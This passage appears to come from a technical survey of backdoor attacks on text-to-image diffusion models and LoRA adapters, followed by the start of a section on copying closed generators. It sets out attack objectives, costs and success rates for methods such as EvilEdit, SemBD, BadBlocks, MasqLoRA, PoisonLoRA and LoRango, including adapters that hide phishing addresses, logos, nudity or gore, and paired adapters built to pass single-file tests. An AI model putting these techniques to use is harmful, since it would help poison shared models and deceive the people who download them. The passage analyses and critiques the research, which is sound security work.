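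When a prompt contains the trigger, the edited layer produces the keys or values that the original layer would have produced for the target. The attack needs no training images. The paper's title includes the phrase "in one second", while Lin and colleagues measured 17 seconds in their benchmark, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

A fixed trigger word has a drawback for the attacker, which is that a defender can search for it by trying many words. SemBD, the 2026 attack that uses the meaning of a scene as its trigger, is harder to search for. The attacker writes several descriptions of the same scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and trains the key and value matrices to minimise

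$$\sum_i \lVert W' c_{\mathrm{scene}}^{(i)} - W c_{\mathrm{target}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert W' c_{\mathrm{part}}^{(j)} - W c_{\mathrm{part}}^{(j)}\rVert^2$$

The first sum maps every wording of the scene to the target. The second sum keeps the model's response to fragments of those descriptions unchanged, so that a cat alone, or a yard alone, does not activate the backdoor. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this constraint. The target prompt describes several related things because some detectors look for the pattern that a single target object leaves in the attention weights.

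*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tested its backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 new paraphrases, and all of them activated it. This happens because paraphrases have similar encodings, and multiplying similar encodings by the same matrix $W$ gives similar keys and values. If two encodings are at most a distance $\epsilon$ apart, the results are at most $\epsilon\lVert W\rVert$ apart, where $\lVert W\rVert$ measures the size of the matrix.

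But incomplete versions of the scene also have similar encodings, so they can activate the backdoor when the attacker doesn't intend it. Adding the second sum cut the share of incomplete prompts that activated the backdoor from 78% to 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 81% to 6% on SDXL, a larger and newer model. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the test prompts came from the same kind of fragments that the training penalises.

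A harder test used complete sentences with one element missing. On SDXL, 38% of prompts without the subject and 30% of prompts without the scene still activated the backdoor. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rates were 7% and 18%. Unrelated prompts never activated it on either model. The attacker can reduce accidental activations by choosing an unusual scene, but a user who happens to describe most of that scene may well get the target.

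The backdoor also survives further training on clean images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ASR stayed above 90% whether this training updated the whole model or only a LoRA adapter. Pruning, which deletes a share of the weights, removed the backdoor completely only when it deleted half of them. That also severely degraded image quality, raising FID from 24 to 48.

### The falling cost of a backdoor

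Wu and colleagues studied how much of the U-Net an attacker has to retrain. Their attack, BadBlocks, trains only parts of the stage where the U-Net enlarges its output, with all other weights frozen. They ran it and three earlier attacks on a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, to compare them. Each epoch is one pass over 20,000 samples, and the full model has 1,066 million weights.

| Attack | Part changed | Weights changed | GPU memory | Time per epoch |
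|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser and text encoder | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | Part of the denoiser | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

BadBlocks changes about 2% as many weights as BadT2I does and needs less than a third of the memory. Wu and colleagues ran it on gaming graphics cards with 12 and 16 gigabytes of memory, so the attacker does not need to rent professional hardware.

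The smaller change did not weaken the backdoor. ASR was 99.95% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.82% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 99.97% on Realistic Vision 4.0, a popular community model. FID worsened slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 17.98 to 18.78, but improved on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 24.74 to 22.23, and on Realistic Vision 4.0, from 19.97 to 19.37. These ASRs are based on how closely the output resembles a chosen target, so they are little guide to performance on object swaps, where other attacks have been less successful.

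Training more blocks did not help and could weaken the backdoor. Wu and colleagues applied the same restriction to a Rickrolling-style attack with text triggers. Its ASR stayed at 98% to 99%, while its FID improved from 26–32 to 18–20, probably because the weights the attacker leaves unchanged keep working normally. With few poisoned examples, however, a single block reproduces detailed targets poorly.

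The time column's figure of 3.2 hours per epoch for Rickrolling needs some caution, because Struppek and colleagues reported 100 seconds for a whole backdoor and Lin and colleagues measured just under five minutes. Wu and colleagues ran at least some of their Rickrolling tests one sample at a time, which saves memory but is slow. BadBlocks takes much less compute than retraining a full U-Net, but EvilEdit is far quicker than BadBlocks, and so is Rickrolling when its training runs at normal speed.

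### Comparing attacks under one protocol

Papers use their own triggers, targets and judges, so their results are hard to compare. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues removes some of these differences. In its object-swap test, every attack had to replace a dog with a cat in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and GPT-4o judged the images.

| Attack | ASR | Other prompt content kept | FID | Time to insert |
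|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (fixed target prompt) | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.25 | 5 minutes |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% | 18.44 | 39 minutes |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17.67 | 17 seconds |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% | 17.95 | 3.9 hours |

Textual inversion personalises a model by learning an encoding for one new token from a handful of pictures (six in this case) and changing nothing else. A related attack that retrains model weights, also on six pictures, had a lower ASR (51.3%) and a much worse FID (38.25).

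Among these four, the attacks with the highest ASR keep the least of the user's prompt. For Rickrolling this is largely by design, because the version in the table replaces the whole prompt with another one. An attacker who wants to alter other people's pictures unnoticed would probably prefer EvilEdit, even though it fails about four times in ten.

That failure rate is uncertain. The SemBD paper tested EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reports an ASR of 100%, against 37% to 61% in the benchmark. The two studies agree closely on Rickrolling, at about 97%, and differ moderately on BadT2I, at 54% and 40%. EvilEdit may be more sensitive to the choice of trigger and target than the other two attacks. Neither figure for EvilEdit is very reliable until it has been tested on many such pairs.

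Attacks that reproduce a fixed image also varied in speed and accuracy. BadDiffusion and the version of VillanDiffusion with noise triggers each took about 67 minutes on CIFAR-10, while TrojDiff took 23 hours. TrojDiff's average squared pixel error was 0.07, although its paper reports errors as low as about 0.0001. The caption-trigger version of VillanDiffusion was the most accurate, with an error of 0.001, but it took 29 hours. Lin and colleagues count its FID of 28.81 as a heavy loss of quality, but that conclusion is doubtful because they tested it on different images and a different model from the other attacks.

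### Damage around the target

All these papers use FID or a similar average to show that ordinary prompts still work. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that such averages hide damage on prompts close to the target. They put a Rickrolling backdoor into Stable Diffusion 1.4, with black-and-white photographs as the target style. When they asked for a black and white photo of a cat without using the trigger, the model drew the cat in colour.

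To measure the effect, they wrote 120 prompts that asked for the target style in various words and 120 matching prompts that did not. They then compared how far the backdoor had moved each prompt's encoding. For the black-and-white target, the encodings of prompts that asked for the style moved 9.4 times as far on average as the others. The ratio was 3.2 for a blurry style and only 1.5 when the target was a dog.

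The two goals of encoder training offer an explanation. One term holds ordinary prompts in place, and the other drags triggered prompts towards the target. The target itself hardly moves, but the region around it has to stretch to make room. If $\Delta f(x)$ is how far the backdoor moves prompt $x$, then for a prompt at a small distance $\delta$ from the target $x_0$,

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\delta$$

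The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the movement changes as one leaves the target. Chen and Zhu found that this rate was unusually high near target styles, and that the movement was mostly along a few directions. The backdoor can move "grayscale image" and "monochrome photo" by quite different amounts, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

Earlier tests missed this because few captions in a general test set describe black-and-white pictures. Chen and Zhu report that previous work found the average match between prompt and image fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28. For prompts about the target style, they found drops of up to 0.10, a third of the score.

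The evidence for object targets is much weaker. With a dog as the target, related and unrelated prompts showed no significant difference overall. The differences were also tiny among the worst-affected prompts, which Chen and Zhu cite as a sign of hidden damage. At the worst 5% mark, related prompts lost 0.026 and unrelated ones 0.023. At the worst 1% mark, unrelated prompts lost slightly more than related ones. Textual inversion, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, also caused little damage.

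An attacker who changes the encoder to add a style takes a risk that does not show up in FID. A photographer who often asks for monochrome pictures would notice that the model is bad at them, but would more likely blame its quality than suspect a backdoor. Chen and Zhu leave attacks on the denoiser to future work. SemBD's activations on incomplete scenes suggest that edits to cross-attention can also affect prompts with similar meanings, at least when the attacker does nothing to prevent it.

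### Do the results apply to newer models?

The noise-trigger results come largely from CIFAR-10 and small collections of faces. They show that the mechanism works, but few people would download a model that generates 32-pixel images like those in CIFAR-10. Most of the text-trigger results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Realistic Vision 4.0 is built on version 1.5, so testing it adds less variety than testing an unrelated model would.

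The newest architecture in these tests is SDXL, from 2023. SemBD averaged an ASR of 99.6% on SDXL over five pairs of scene and target, compared with 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, some incomplete prompts accidentally activated the backdoor more often on SDXL, possibly because its encodings of complete and incomplete scenes are closer together.

SDXL still uses a U-Net with cross-attention, but the later open model families Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers. The attacks would probably not all transfer equally well to them. BadBlocks relies on the upsampling stage of a U-Net, which these models lack, so an attacker would have to work out again which layers to target. Rickrolling changes one text encoder, but newer models often combine two or three, and an unmodified encoder might partly offset the altered one.

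Training on a chosen image with captions that contain the trigger does not depend on the U-Net. Any generator that learns from captioned images can learn a false association this way, and an attacker with all the weights can keep training until it does. Newer open models are probably vulnerable too.

The compute figures are less likely to hold for SDXL, because its U-Net is about three times as large as that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and retraining a larger network takes more memory and time. But editing the key and value matrices should still take little compute. SemBD's loss involves only those matrices and some encoded sentences, so the attacker can insert the backdoor without running the denoiser.

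## How can a LoRA file carry a backdoor, and does it survive mixing?

EvilEdit puts a backdoor into a full model by changing its cross-attention matrices. A LoRA adapter can change the same matrices, so an attacker can put the backdoor in an adapter without modifying the base model. The user can then keep a base model they already like. But the attacker has to fit the backdoor into a low-rank update, and the backdoor has to keep working with base models and other adapters that the attacker has never seen.

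### Three ways to tamper with an adapter

An attacker can publish their own adapter with a hidden function, alter someone else's adapter and upload the result, or replace a file after a user has chosen it.

Attackers have the most freedom when they publish their own adapter, because they can design the advertised function and the hidden one together. However, they have to make something that people want to download. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a scenario in which a producer trains an adapter for a stated task, and a consumer merges it with the base model that the producer names. MasqLoRA and LoRango, two attacks on image models, also assume that the attacker publishes the adapter.

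An attacker can reuse someone else's work by altering an existing adapter. In their attack on language models, Chen and colleagues keep the original adapter's architecture. PoisonLoRA, an attack on image models, has two versions. One edits a popular adapter's weights directly, and the other trains a look-alike from that adapter's outputs.

An attacker who replaces a file after the user has chosen it, perhaps by taking over the publisher's account, doesn't need to attract users. A website that fetches adapters automatically might load the new version without anybody looking at it. None of the experiments in this section tests such a swap. The backdoor should work just as well, since the file could be the same one the attacker would otherwise have published. It is less clear how easily an attacker could make the swap, or whether users would notice that a familiar adapter had changed. Signing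 files could expose the change, as a later section explains.

### Backdoors from a handful of pictures

Before anyone put backdoors into image adapters, *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed how to create a backdoor from a few pictures, using methods that people already used to teach a model one new thing. Someone who wants pictures of their own dog trains the model on several photographs of it with a caption such as "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a made-up name. The attacker trains the model on pictures that don't match the caption. In one example, the phrase "beautiful car" made the model generate a picture of a chow chow.

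Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways to plant a backdoor. A "nouveau-token" attack uses textual inversion to make a new token stand for the target, so prompts without that token can't trigger the backdoor. A "legacy-token" attack builds the trigger out of existing tokens and retrains the denoiser. If "[V] dog" has to mean a particular car, the model must draw that car for "[V] dog" while still drawing dogs for "dog". Because the two prompts are so similar, it sometimes draws the car and sometimes a dog.

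In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, the second kind of attack had the lower attack success rate, which fits this explanation. In both attacks, the attacker publishes a complete model, but the conflict that weakens the second attack is worse in an adapter.

### Why a low rank makes a sharp trigger hard to learn

Ordinary training can fail badly at putting a single backdoor in a LoRA, even at rank eight. *When LoRA Betrays* trained standard adapters on pictures of cars captioned "car", mixed with pictures of a target (a cat, a dog or a plane) captioned "cool car". Averaged over the three targets, the trigger worked in 5.4% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

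The two captions are nearly the same, and that causes the trouble. For an encoded prompt $c$, an adapter at strength 1 changes a layer's output by $BAc$. The attacker wants a large change for "cool car" and almost none for "car", and the difference between the two changes is

$$BA\,c_{\mathrm{cool\,car}} - BA\,c_{\mathrm{car}} = BA\,(c_{\mathrm{cool\,car}} - c_{\mathrm{car}})$$

If the encodings are close together, $BA$ has to magnify a small difference enough to change the output from a car to a cat. Ordinary examples train the adapter to draw a car, while poisoned examples train it to draw a cat from almost the same input. *When LoRA Betrays* compares the low-rank correction to a low-pass filter, which keeps broad, smooth changes and loses sharp local ones.

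This comparison slightly overstates the problem. In principle, a rank-one correction can respond only to what "cool" adds, not to "car", and produce whatever output the attacker wants. A low rank therefore doesn't rule out a sharp trigger, but ordinary training doesn't find one while it is also using the same few directions for the adapter's advertised purpose.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, studied a related effect in language models. They looked at how strongly a training step on one input, $x$, changes the model's output on another, $x'$. If $K_{\mathrm{full}}$ is this influence when training changes all of a layer's weights, the influence under LoRA is

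$$K_{\mathrm{LoRA}}(x,x') = K_{\mathrm{full}}(x,x') + h(x)^T\,(A^TA - I)\,h(x')$$

Here $h(x)$ is what the layer receives for input $x$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. At full rank, with suitable starting values for $A$, $A^TA$ equals $I$ and the extra term disappears. At a low rank, $A$ maps most directions in $h$ to zero, so differences between inputs along those directions don't affect what the layer learns. The theory assumes infinitely wide networks, but the experimental results are consistent with it. LoRA training resisted backdoors better than full training, although general poisoning damaged it more.

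This result is reassuring for people who train an adapter on data that an attacker has contaminated. It is much less reassuring when the adapter is trained by the attacker, who can change the training objective as well as the data. The resistance also isn't absolute. In *LoRATK* (2024), also about language models, poisoning 1% to 2% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor. One backdoor in a coding adapter reached 85%, while the adapter's coding score fell only from 0.198 to 0.194.

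### How MasqLoRA avoids the conflict

MasqLoRA is the attack that *When LoRA Betrays* presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It changes what the trigger means before the denoiser receives it. The adapter corrects the text encoder as well as the U-Net, and training moves the trigger's encoding towards the target's, much as Rickrolling does with a whole encoder. If $E_a$, $E_p$ and $E_n$ are the encodings of the trigger, the target and the ordinary object, the extra loss is

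$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \big(1-\cos(E_a,E_p)\big)^2 + \big(1+\cos(E_a,E_n)\big)^2$$

The cosine is 1 when two encodings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term therefore pulls "cool" towards "cat", and the second pushes it away from "car". The denoiser then receives an encoding close to that of an ordinary prompt for a cat, which it can already draw. MasqLoRA also gives poisoned examples more weight at the noisiest steps, which determine the overall layout of the picture.

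With these changes, the ASR rose from 5.4% to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 4.9% to 99.6% on SDXL. The multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 triggered images for each target. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the MasqLoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 28 million weights and the plainly poisoned one had 15 million. But the ASR was also low without the extra loss, so the larger adapter can't be the whole explanation.

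MasqLoRA had little effect on normal images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, was 31.4 with MasqLoRA and 32.4 with a clean adapter. FID was 15.97 with MasqLoRA and 15.54 with a plainly poisoned adapter. Given the same prompt and starting noise, the perceptual difference from a clean adapter's images was 0.118 for MasqLoRA and 0.117 for plain poisoning. MasqLoRA's working backdoor therefore did hardly more damage to normal images than plain poisoning, whose backdoor fails. When the extra loss was given too much weight, however, requests for a plain car began to produce cats.

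The 99.8% figure comes from a test with one trigger phrase and one ordinary object. In a second test, the adapters offered an artistic style but hid six kinds of harmful content, and the ASR was 75% to 88%. The trigger was a phrase that many people add to their prompts out of habit, so ordinary users would set off the backdoor frequently.

*LoRango* later repeated the MasqLoRA attack on SDXL and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.3%. On transformer-based models, the ASR was only 20% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% for FLUX. Those two tests used 20 images each, but the drop from 90% is too large to be chance.

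### Poisoning a popular adapter

*Customization under Fire*, a paper for the security conference CCS 2026, has the widest set of tests on image adapters. Its attack, PoisonLoRA, involves users, hosting platforms and an attacker. Users pick adapters by preview images and download counts, then load them however they like. Platforms are supposed to keep harmful files out. The attacker works on consumer hardware, controls only their own uploads, and doesn't know which base model or other adapters a user will choose.

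The attack has two forms, which differ in who is meant to trigger it. In concept hijacking, ordinary users trigger it by typing an everyday word. For example, a request for sportswear might produce clothes with a particular brand's logo. In task injection, the trigger is a secret phrase, and only people who know it can make the adapter produce prohibited content. The paper suggests that an attacker might sell the phrase.

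For concept hijacking, the attacker starts with a popular adapter, the teacher, and uses it to generate a small set of pictures. The attacker then makes altered copies with the logo in the image and the trigger in the caption. A new adapter, the student, learns from both sets:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon_{\mathrm{student}}(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_{\mathrm{teacher}}(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon_{\mathrm{student}}(z'_t,t,c') - \varepsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

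The first part of the loss trains the student to match the teacher's noise predictions on ordinary pictures $z_t$ with captions $c$. The second part is the usual denoising loss on the altered pictures $z'_t$ with captions $c'$. About 15 examples were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%.

Task injection needs no pictures. It edits the existing adapter's corrections to the key and value matrices. If $\Delta W$ is the original correction and $\Delta\hat W$ the edited one, the aim is

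$$(W + \alpha\,\Delta\hat W)\,c_{\mathrm{trigger}} \approx (W + \alpha\,\Delta W)\,c_{\mathrm{target}}$$

with the response to ordinary prompts unchanged. This is EvilEdit's method, except that the whole edit has to fit in the adapter. It took 17 seconds, while training an ordinary adapter took about five minutes and concept hijacking took 17 to 25 minutes.

The experiments covered seven popular adapters, eight base models and more than 200,000 images. They used five adapters for each of four targets: a sports brand's logo, a phishing-style web address, nudity and gore. Across these 20 combinations, the ASR ranged from 85% to 100% and averaged 93%. The researchers also tested the online generators of Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese model-sharing site. On Civitai, the ASR was 85% to 100% for the logo and the web address. The abstract's "approximately 100%" is fair for most of the Civitai results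 and generous for the rest. The platforms' checks did not flag the poisoned uploads, which the researchers kept private and later deleted.

In the same setting, seven earlier attacks, including VillanDiffusion and LoRATK, had an ASR of 0% to 2% for three of the targets and at most 7.4% for the logo. Even the 7.4% means little, because the base model without any adapter drew the logo in 13.8% of sportswear images. *Customization under Fire* attributes these failures to the low rank and the small amount of training data. Rank clearly matters for detailed targets, since the ASR for the web address rose from nearly zero at the lowest rank tested to over 95% at eight times that rank. An attacker can choose the higher rank and still keep the file small.

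Two details make the results look somewhat better than they are. GPT-4o judged the images first, and people then carefully rechecked the ones it had rejected but only skimmed the rest, so corrections would tend to raise the ASR. The paper also describes accidental activation as close to zero, and it was at most 6% in the main local tests. But when prompts without the trigger were run on the online platforms, the logo appeared in up to 24% of images on Civitai and up to 27% on Liblib, depending on the sampler. A user who kept seeing the same logo in unrelated images would probably become suspicious.

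The hijacking backdoors can also depend on the adapter's activation word, the word its page tells users to type to get its style. With one adapter, the web address appeared in 97.8% of images when the prompt contained both the trigger and the activation word, but in 10.8% when it contained the trigger alone, probably because the training captions also contained the activation word. This suits an attacker whose victims type the activation word as instructed.

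### Weights add, but behaviour does not

When a user loads two adapters, the program adds both corrections to each weight matrix:

$$W' = W + \alpha_1B_1A_1 + \alpha_2B_2A_2$$

This sum keeps both corrections in full. A merging tool can store it exactly in one file by placing $B_1$ and $B_2$ side by side and $A_1$ above $A_2$, which increases the rank. Other merging methods change the corrections. Averaging two adapters halves the strength of each. Adding the $B$ matrices and adding the $A$ matrices creates two extra products, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which neither file contained.

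The effects on the picture don't add up so neatly, because what one layer produces is the input to the next. Take two layers, $U$ followed by $V$. If one adapter changes $U$ by $\Delta_1$ and the other changes $V$ by $\Delta_2$, the result for an input $x$ is

$$(V+\Delta_2)(U+\Delta_1)x = VUx + V\Delta_1x + \Delta_2Ux + \Delta_2\Delta_1x$$

The last term exists only when both adapters are present. Real networks also have nonlinear functions between their layers, and these can have a larger effect. For example, a gate might pass on only the part of a signal above 1. If each adapter raises the signal from 0 to 0.6, neither has any effect alone, but together they raise it to 1.2 and the gate passes on 0.2. An adapter that lowers the signal could also switch off another adapter's backdoor. Finding out whether a backdoor will survive therefore requires running the model, not just adding up the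 weights.

**Changing the strength.** Even with one adapter, doubling the correction doesn't double its effect. These are results from *Customization under Fire* for three poisoned adapters:

| Strength | Web address, with trigger | Web address, without trigger | Logo, with trigger | Gore, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0% | 78% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% | 92% | 100% |
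| 1.2 | 96% | 16% | 98% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 66% | 100% | 6% |

Increasing the adapter's strength from 0.8 to 1.0 makes the correction a quarter larger but raises the ASR for the web address from 4% to 98%. A user who keeps the strength low might therefore never see this backdoor. At 1.5, the address would appear on most ordinary pictures. The gore backdoor almost stops working at that strength, perhaps because the pictures start to degrade.

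**Adding other adapters.** A second adapter adds $\alpha_2B_2A_2c$ to a layer's response to the trigger. To cancel the backdoor, this term would have to point nearly opposite to the backdoor's contribution, and there is no reason to expect that from an adapter made by someone else. The second adapter can still mask the backdoor if its contribution is large enough.

*Customization under Fire* merged a poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean one. At equal strengths, the web address appeared in 97% of triggered images when the prompt contained both activation words, and in 76% when it contained neither. When the clean adapter was 1.5 times as strong as the poisoned one, these figures fell to 73% and 29%.

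In a longer test on Civitai, the researchers merged a poisoned adapter with clean ones, one after another. The ASR stayed at 100% for both the logo and the web address through all five reported merges, although the researchers mention more than five in the abstract.

The merging method probably matters a great deal. If each merge had averaged the old file with a new one, the poisoned adapter's share would have fallen to 1/32 after five merges. On its own at half strength, the web address backdoor had an ASR of 0% on at least four adapters. The ASR of 100% after five merges therefore suggests that the poisoned correction stayed close to full strength throughout. Repeated averaging would probably weaken a backdoor much faster.

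*When LoRA Betrays* instead tested up to four MasqLoRA adapters, each with its own backdoor, together in one model. The ASR fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for object targets and from 81.4% to 65.5% for style adapters. The CLIP score of the style adapters also fell, from 30.6 to 23.4, so stacking enough of these adapters to weaken the backdoors also degrades the user's images.

**Changing the base model.** A different base model replaces $W$ with $W+D$. When $D$ is small, the trigger still produces roughly the response the attacker planned. *Customization under Fire* made its poisoned adapters on DreamShaper and loaded them into other community models. The ASR was 94% to 100% on three models on Civitai and 83% to 100% on four on Liblib. On Civitai, the ASR was also 100% with all five samplers, whereas a change of sampler can defeat a trigger in the starting noise.

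These base models are all closely related, since an adapter made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs a model with matrices of the same shapes. The tests show that a backdoor can survive a move between versions of one model. Moving to SDXL or FLUX would require a new adapter.

PoisonLoRA also prepares its backdoors for such changes during training. The idea is that a new base model and a new strength have the same effect as a change to the adapter itself. If the base changes by $D$ and the strength by $a$, then

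$$W + D + (\alpha+a)BA = W + \alpha(BA+E), \qquad E = \frac{D + a\,BA}{\alpha}$$

A second adapter fits the same formula, with $D = \alpha_2B_2A_2$. At each training step, the attack estimates the small change to the adapter that would weaken the backdoor most, and trains the adapter so that the backdoor still works after that change. In theory, this also protects the backdoor against every change of base model or strength for which $E$ is small enough.

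The theory doesn't fully cover a change of base model, because small changes to $B$ and $A$ can only produce an $E$ of low rank, while the difference between two base models can have any rank. The experiments don't show how much the extra training helps, because adapters poisoned without it had an ASR of about 0% to 1% even before mixing. LoRango's training doesn't include this step, and its backdoors survive similar changes, so the extra training may not be essential.

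### Two adapters that act only together

*LoRango*, from September 2026, exploits the fact that the behaviour of combined adapters is not simply the sum of their separate behaviours. The attacker publishes two adapters, a Signature and a Payload, and each does an advertised job on its own, such as adding a style. Loading the second adapter alongside the first triggers the backdoor, which redirects the image as the attacker intended, whatever the prompt says.

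To isolate what comes from the combination, the paper compares four pictures made with the same prompt and noise. If $y$ measures the result with the Signature $S$, the Payload $P$, both or neither, the interaction is

$$I = y_{S+P} - y_S - y_P + y_{\varnothing}$$

If the effects were additive, $I$ would be zero. The attacker wants $I$ to be large for matching adapters and close to zero for all others.

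The Signature adds a faint fixed pattern, $c_i$, to the numbers passing through the denoiser. The Payload contains a reader, $w_j$, which responds to one particular pattern, and two branches whose outputs normally cancel. The pattern upsets this balance by shifting a gate in one of the branches. To a first approximation, the output is

$$R_{ij} \approx u_j\big[\phi(b+\delta_{ij}) - \phi(b)\big], \qquad \delta_{ij} = w_j^T(a_i c_i)$$

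Here $u_j$ is the change the Payload can make to the picture, $b$ is the gate's normal level, $a_i$ is the strength of the pattern, and $\phi$ is GELU, a smooth gating function that the model already uses. Without a pattern, both $\delta_{ij}$ and the bracket are zero. If $b$ is 0, a shift of 1 makes the bracket 0.84, while a shift of 0.02 makes it 0.01. The attacker chooses patterns nearly at right angles to one another, so that a reader gets a large shift from its matching Signature and a tiny one from any other.

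Both files are ordinary LoRA adapters and load in the standard way. The attack success rate (ASR) with matching pairs was 97.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL, over 3,000 images each. With only one of the two adapters, it was 2.8% to 4.6%.

To test whether the wrong partners also set off the backdoor, the researchers made four pairs and tried all 16 combinations, with 100 images for each. Mismatched pairs activated the target in 0.5% of 1,200 images. In a second test with eight pairs, mismatched pairs never activated it in 5,600 images. The paper also reports that matching pairs moved 93% to 99% of images towards the target in the first test and all of them in the second. These percentages are not directly comparable with the activation rates because they count any movement towards the target, which is an easier standard to meet.

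The average size of the movement is a fairer comparison because it uses one scale for both. With four pairs, images moved towards the target by 0.025 to 0.085 for matching adapters and by no more than 0.001 for mismatched ones. With eight pairs, the smallest movement for a matching pair was 0.096, and the largest for a mismatched pair was 0.009 in either direction. In both tests, the smallest matching movement was at least ten times the largest mismatched one. However, each adapter in the eight-pair version, when used on its own, changed ordinary images about twice as much as in the four-pair version, though still very little.

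The cancelling branches help keep the files inconspicuous. Removing the part that suppresses leftover effects on the output left the ASR at 97%, but raised the average squared pixel error of an adapter used on its own from 0.005 to 0.071. The attack was also more successful when it used more layers of the denoiser, with an ASR of 99% for eight layers and 46% for one.

LoRango survives mixing about as well as PoisonLoRA does. Its ASR was 87% to 99% with four unrelated adapters also loaded, and 95% to 100% on RealVisXL, a community version of SDXL. The size of the effect was less stable. Unrelated adapters reduced it by up to 31% in some cases and increased it by up to 35% in others, as one would expect if the adapters' effects on behaviour don't add. New versions of the attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 3 (95%) and FLUX (80%). Each was tested with only 20 images, so the true rate for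 FLUX could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The attack works only if someone loads both files. The attacker could advertise them as companions, but *LoRango* did not measure how often people would use them together. But the backdoor is also hard to find, because testing each adapter separately will not reveal it, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a collection of 1,000 adapters contains 499,500 pairs.

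### Would a poisoned adapter spread like a virus?

*Customization under Fire* argues that poisoned adapters could spread through a community like viruses. Users would merge a poisoned file with others and upload the result, which other users would then merge into their own files. The contamination would grow in "a geometric progression".

Whether it grows depends on a simple product. Suppose an infected file gets $d$ downloads, a share $m$ of those users publish a merge that contains it, and the backdoor survives a merge with probability $s$. Each infected file then leads on average to

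$$R = d \times m \times s$$

new ones. If 100 people download each file, 0.5% of them publish a merge, and the backdoor always survives, $R$ is 0.5. The chain then dies out after two infected files on average, counting the first. If 2% publish a merge, $R$ is 2 and the number of infected files doubles with each round.

The experiments measured only $s$, the survival of the backdoor, which was high. But the researchers chose the adapters and strengths themselves, and they tested one chain of merges for each target. Other people might merge adapters in ways that weaken the poisoned part more.

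The evidence that people would download a poisoned adapter is indirect. In a small trial, harmless look-alikes of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. This suggests that an attacker could find some first victims by copying a popular adapter, but a merge by an unknown user might attract far fewer people. The paper presents the trial as a supporting case and makes no general claim about growth.

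There is better evidence that users would not reject the poisoned files for poor quality. In blind comparisons of images from Civitai, people preferred the poisoned adapter over the original in 40% to 60% of cases, with ties counted as half.

The share of users who publish merges, $m$, is the least certain part. *Customization under Fire* cites a Civitai search for "lora merge" that returned 20,802 results. So people do publish merges, but this number doesn't show what share of downloads leads to one. A user would also have to like the merged adapter enough to share it. After three merges, the logo appeared in 14% of images from prompts without the trigger, and a user who noticed might discard the file. It appeared in none after four or five merges, so more merging can raise or lower the risk of discovery.

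LoRango is poorly suited to spreading this way. A merge that contains only the Signature or only the Payload is harmless until somebody adds the other. If a merge contains both, the trigger is built in, so the merge redirects every picture and its maker would probably notice before uploading it.

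## Can an attacker copy an image generator it can only query?

Every attack described so far begins with weights the attacker can download. A closed generator's weights stay on the company's servers, so an attacker who wants to publish a backdoored version must first build a substitute from the images any customer can get.

An attacker seems to need only a handful of pictures to copy a narrow skill, such as one painter's style. The evidence that an attacker can copy everything a generator can do is much weaker, and the experiments below used open or rebuilt models instead of a current commercial one.

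### Matching outputs and matching usefulness

Model extraction means training a copy on a model's answers to queries, to match its behaviour. Functional imitation aims only for a new model that does the same job, even if its individual answers differ. Many papers use "extraction" for both. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an extraction attack as one that aims to replicate a model's functionality, and uses "fidelity" for how closely the substitute matches the original.

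Fidelity is easy to measure for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, because one can count how often the two models give the same label. It is harder for an image generator, whose pictures depend on random starting noise as well as the prompt. If $g$ is the closed generator, a customer who enters the prompt $p_i$ receives

$$x_i = g(p_i, \varepsilon_i)$$

and usually never sees the noise $\varepsilon_i$. The same prompt entered twice gives two different pictures, so nobody can expect a copy to reproduce either one. A copy can only match the range of pictures that the original produces and how often each kind appears.

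FID can measure both fidelity and usefulness, depending on the reference set. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) collected a million images from a diffusion model with 777 million weights (the teacher) and used them to train a model with 31 million weights (the student). The student's FID was 4.53 against the teacher's images and 8.50 against real photographs. The teacher's FID against real photographs was 2.06.

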